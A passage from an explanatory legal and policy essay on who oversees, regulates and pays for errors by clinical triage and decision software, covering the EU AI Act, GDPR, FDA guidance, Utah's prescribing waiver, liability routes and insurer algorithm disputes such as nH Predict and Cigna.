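The last row matters to GP practices because a booking tool that collects symptoms and assesses urgency may well count as a medical device. But classification depends on the software's intended purpose, so a developer could gain by describing triage software as a scheduling tool. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that regulators would look for that purpose in all of a product's documents, including its marketing.

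Developers can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely.

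Under Article 26, the hospital or practice that uses the system must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the authorities.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, interpret the Act as ruling out full automation of high-risk medical systems, but the text seems less strict. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, and requires humans to confirm each result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. A triage algorithm with a human on the loop could therefore comply.

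Article 14 does not say how many errors the overseers must catch or how much time they need. Giorgetti and colleagues describe a clinic that makes its doctors "controllers" of an accurate system and gives them more patients because checking is quick, and the doctors soon approve everything. The clinic could point to trained doctors with the authority to overrule the software, and a regulator would have to argue that they lacked the "necessary support". Planting errors and measuring how many the doctors catch would give both sides better evidence than training certificates.

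### A deadline that many systems can avoid

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also exempts systems already on the market when the articles take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. If a developer sells its first copy of an emergency triage program in November 2027, a private hospital could buy the same version years later and neither article would apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Most software changes often, so regulators will have to decide which updates are significant.

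The amendments also weakened an existing duty on organisations to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Another change should help hospitals that alter a system's purpose so much that they become legally responsible as its provider. The original developer must tell them about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the developer had clearly ruled out turning it into a high-risk system. The rules may change again, since the Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI duties it can limit for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. Eglovitch describes a separate proposal to move most AI requirements for medical devices into device law.

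### The FDA's line between advice and a device

The US has no general equivalent of Article 14. Federal control depends mainly on whether software counts as a medical device, and Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software probably falls outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows its reasoning. It probably falls inside if it interprets images or signals, gives time-critical directives or doesn't show its logic.

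The exclusion also requires that a health professional be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. An autonomous algorithm can't meet this condition, because no professional sees the recommendation before it takes effect. Software that advises patients directly is generally a device too, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

Under this condition, as described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the developer must intend the software to let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. A nurse who approves 200 recommendations without reading them may make the program autonomous in practice, even though it legally remains a source of advice.

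According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, under new guidance the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if the software meets the other conditions. This may make unthinking approval more common, because a single answer is easier to approve without thinking than a list of options.

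Xu (2026) argues in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that language models fail the review condition even when a clinician tries to check them. A model's explanation is another output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may also cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim, and it can present a doubtful answer confidently. The argument is weaker where a clinician can check the answer directly, as with a dose based on weight.

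### What a state can waive

American states decide who may prescribe, so Utah could waive its licensing rules for Doctronic. Eric Bressman, a doctor quoted in the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, said this amounted to giving a medical licence to something that is not human. Steinbrook (2026), who directs health research at Public Citizen, objects that software is not a licensed professional and should not refill prescriptions by itself.

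A state can waive its own law but not federal law. The Associated Press reported that federal law is also an obstacle to AI prescribing. The FDA has signalled that it won't intervene in Utah, but this is weaker than an authorisation because the agency has not certified that the product is safe and could change its mind. A company expanding to other states would need a waiver or new law in each, and would still depend on the FDA choosing not to intervene.

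### Who pays when no clinician decided

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused harm. If software booked an appointment and no clinician read the patient's form, the patient has no individual clinician's decision to criticise. A doctor who agreed to supervise the software could still be liable for supervising it carelessly, for example by ignoring a run of similar mistakes.

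Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, but software is not an employee. The patient can instead argue that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring the software. A hospital would struggle to rebut that argument if it never asked for the miss rate, or if it used the software on kinds of patients it had never been tested on.

The third route is a claim against the developer for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI. The patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link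 if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

However, software that makes an error is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software that misses 3% of melanomas, as its developer said it would, may meet that standard, and the patients whose melanomas it misses may get no compensation. The man in the earlier example, whose crusted melanoma the software missed, would have a stronger claim because the developer's own tests had revealed that weakness. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. A court might apply similar reasoning to a type of lesion that software often misses.

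American law is less settled. Xu notes that in many states it remains unclear whether software is a product for this purpose. Developers can also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, which requires a manufacturer to warn the prescribing doctor rather than the patient. The doctrine relies on a doctor to weigh the warning for each patient, so it fits poorly when an algorithm decides on its own.

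Federal approval can also block claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most rigorous device review, bars many state-law claims about a device's safety. This protection generally doesn't extend to devices, such as UpDoc, that the FDA clears because they resemble an older product. Developers of devices with premarket approval may therefore face fewer lawsuits than developers of cleared devices.

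Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI. The insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will be paid, and it gives the insurer a reason to ask about error rates. But liability insurance normally pays only when somebody is legally liable, so it doesn't settle whether a patient harmed by a prescription renewal would win. New Zealand avoids much of this problem through a public scheme that compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault.

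### One missed heart attack in Europe and America

Suppose the 61-year-old woman's practice bought its booking software in January 2027, soon after it went on sale. The instructions limited it to adults under 50 with coughs and colds. The practice raised the age limit and added back pain without running any tests. The software booked her an appointment for a week from Thursday, and on Sunday she had a heart attack that permanently damaged her heart.

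| Claim | In an EU country | In a US state |
|---|---|---|
| Against the practice | Strong, under national negligence law | Strong, for using the software outside its tested limits |
| Against the developer | Possible without proof of carelessness, if the software was defective | Depends on whether the state treats software as a product, and on any FDA approval |
| Against the supervising doctor | Only if the doctor supervised carelessly | Only if the doctor supervised carelessly |
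| Getting evidence | The court can order disclosure and presume a defect if the developer refuses | Each side can demand documents before trial |

In both places she must also show that the delay caused the damage, so she loses if an earlier appointment would not have prevented it. The developer will say that the practice ignored its instructions. She could reply that the developer should have foreseen this, since the software let a manager change the age limit without any warning. The practice may also take on some of the developer's legal duties by widening the software's purpose. Osborne Clarke warns that this can happen under the AI Act, and Xu raises a similar question about hospitals that alter a product.

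If the instructions had covered 61-year-olds with back pain and the practice had followed them, the practice would have a much better defence, and her case would depend on whether the software was defective. If good tests showed that the software missed fewer heart attacks than nurses did, she might lose every claim, even though a nurse might have spotted her heart attack. The EU planned a separate directive on civil liability for AI, but the Commission listed it for withdrawal in 2025, so a claim against the practice still depends on each country's own law.

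### Making liability follow real review

Xu proposes three tiers of liability, based on how far a system actually operates without meaningful human review, whatever its label. In the middle tier, where a clinician must approve the output, some liability would move to the developer if the output was dangerously wrong, came with a fabricated justification, and could not feasibly be verified by the clinician. These developers would get some legal protection if they disclosed risks, built in safeguards and kept secure records of what the model and clinician did. In the highest tier, patients could bring claims without proving fault.

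In one of Xu's invented cases, a clinic's chatbot rates a patient's suicide risk as low and the patient later dies. Under the rules, clinicians review the chatbot's output, but the workflow sends them only the higher scores, and they have accepted 99% of its low-risk ratings over the past year. Xu says this should trigger a review of whether the chatbot belongs in the highest tier.

The workflow is better evidence than the 99% acceptance rate, which doesn't show how many errors the clinicians caught. A court would need to know what share of the errors they caught, how much time they had and what information they could see.

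Giorgetti and colleagues say clinicians risk becoming a "liability sponge" for the developer and hospital. Basing liability on whether clinicians really reviewed the algorithm's decision would be fairer to them. But if weak review moved all liability to the developer, a hospital could save money by overloading its reviewers, so the hospital should keep a share of the liability whenever it sets the caseload. Xu, who proposes the scheme, says it still needs testing, and no legislature appears to have adopted it.

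### Notice, reasons and a person who can reverse the decision

A quick appeal might prevent harm that compensation can only address afterward. To appeal, a patient needs to know that software made the decision, learn why, and reach someone who can change it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the strongest European rule already in force. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Guidance from European data protection authorities gives decisions affecting access to health services as an example. If a decision relies on health data, the organisation generally needs the patient's explicit consent, or a law that allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation must also protect the patient's rights. When it relies on consent, these include the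 rights to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A practice in the EU that lets software assign urgent and routine appointments on its own needs to address these requirements now, whatever happens to the AI Act.

The word "solely" could let organisations avoid the rule through nominal human review. The authorities advise that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A nurse's signature may therefore not be enough if the algorithm's rating determines the outcome in nearly every case. Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated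 if no human was meaningfully involved.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers significant decisions that a person believes harmed their health, safety or rights, but only if the system is on the Annex III list. If skin-lesion software wrongly clears a patient, the patient would probably have no such right, because that software is high-risk only as a medical device. Emergency triage software may be high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both sets of rules at once, but one passage applies the Annex III classification only where the medical-device classification does not apply. Patients' right to an explanation could depend on which reading prevails. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk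 were, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

The US has no general right of this kind, but state laws fill some of the gap. Texas requires health providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. California requires clinical messages written by generative AI to carry a notice with instructions for reaching a person. It exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, as well as administrative matters such as appointment scheduling. A tool that decides how long a patient waits could again fall outside the rule if it is labeled a scheduler.

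Even a good right of appeal can be too slow. The woman with the aching back needs an answer by Sunday, but the GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request.

### The warning from insurance

American health insurers have used algorithms and rapid review for years, and the resulting disputes show how requiring a human reviewer can fail to protect patients. The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the program to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The patients had Medicare Advantage, private insurance that the US government funds mainly for older people.

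The families allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says that the program is a guide, that doctors make the coverage decisions under Medicare's rules, and that the lawsuit has no merit. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

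Even if both figures are right, they don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If patients appeal 0.2% of the denials and win 90% of those appeals, they correct 18 of the 1,000 errors, or 1.8%. Appeals that patients must start themselves can't replace checks by the insurer.

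The Cigna case involved doctors at every step. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each. A system called PxDx compared each test or procedure with a list of approved diagnoses, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting, not AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost tests. It also said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

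Some rules would still permit reviews as fast as these. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to decide that care is not medically necessary, and has barred AI from denying care on that ground. The decision must consider the patient's own circumstances, but the law sets no minimum time for the review. Arizona goes further by requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Even Arizona's rule would be hard to enforce without records of how long each review took and how often the director disagreed with the recommendation.

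Medicare is now testing such reviews itself in its WISeR pilot, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Companies use AI and other tools to check whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which critics say rewards them for refusing care. The agency that runs Medicare replies that licensed clinicians decide every refusal, that it adjusts the companies' payments for the quality of their reviews, and that the pilot excludes emergency care. Even with these safeguards, a clinician whose employer earns more from refusals has a reason to agree when the software recommends one.

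WISeR's software cannot refuse treatment alone, so a clinician is involved in the decision that is more dangerous for the patient. Autonomous triage often leaves the more dangerous decision to software. DERM, for example, acts alone only when it clears a patient. Lawmakers who apply this insurance rule to triage should treat a discharge or a long wait as a refusal of care.

A GP practice does not have to wait for them. Below each booking, it could say that software chose the slot, list the answers that mattered most, and give a phone number for reaching a nurse the same day. If software books 91% of 600 requests a day and 5% of those patients call, the nurse has about 27 calls, which take less than two hours at four minutes each. The nurse must be able to move the appointment during the call, and the practice should count how often this happens. Seeing the answers might also prompt the woman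 to notice that she had left out her breathlessness while there was still time to correct it, which a right to an explanation after the heart attack could not do.
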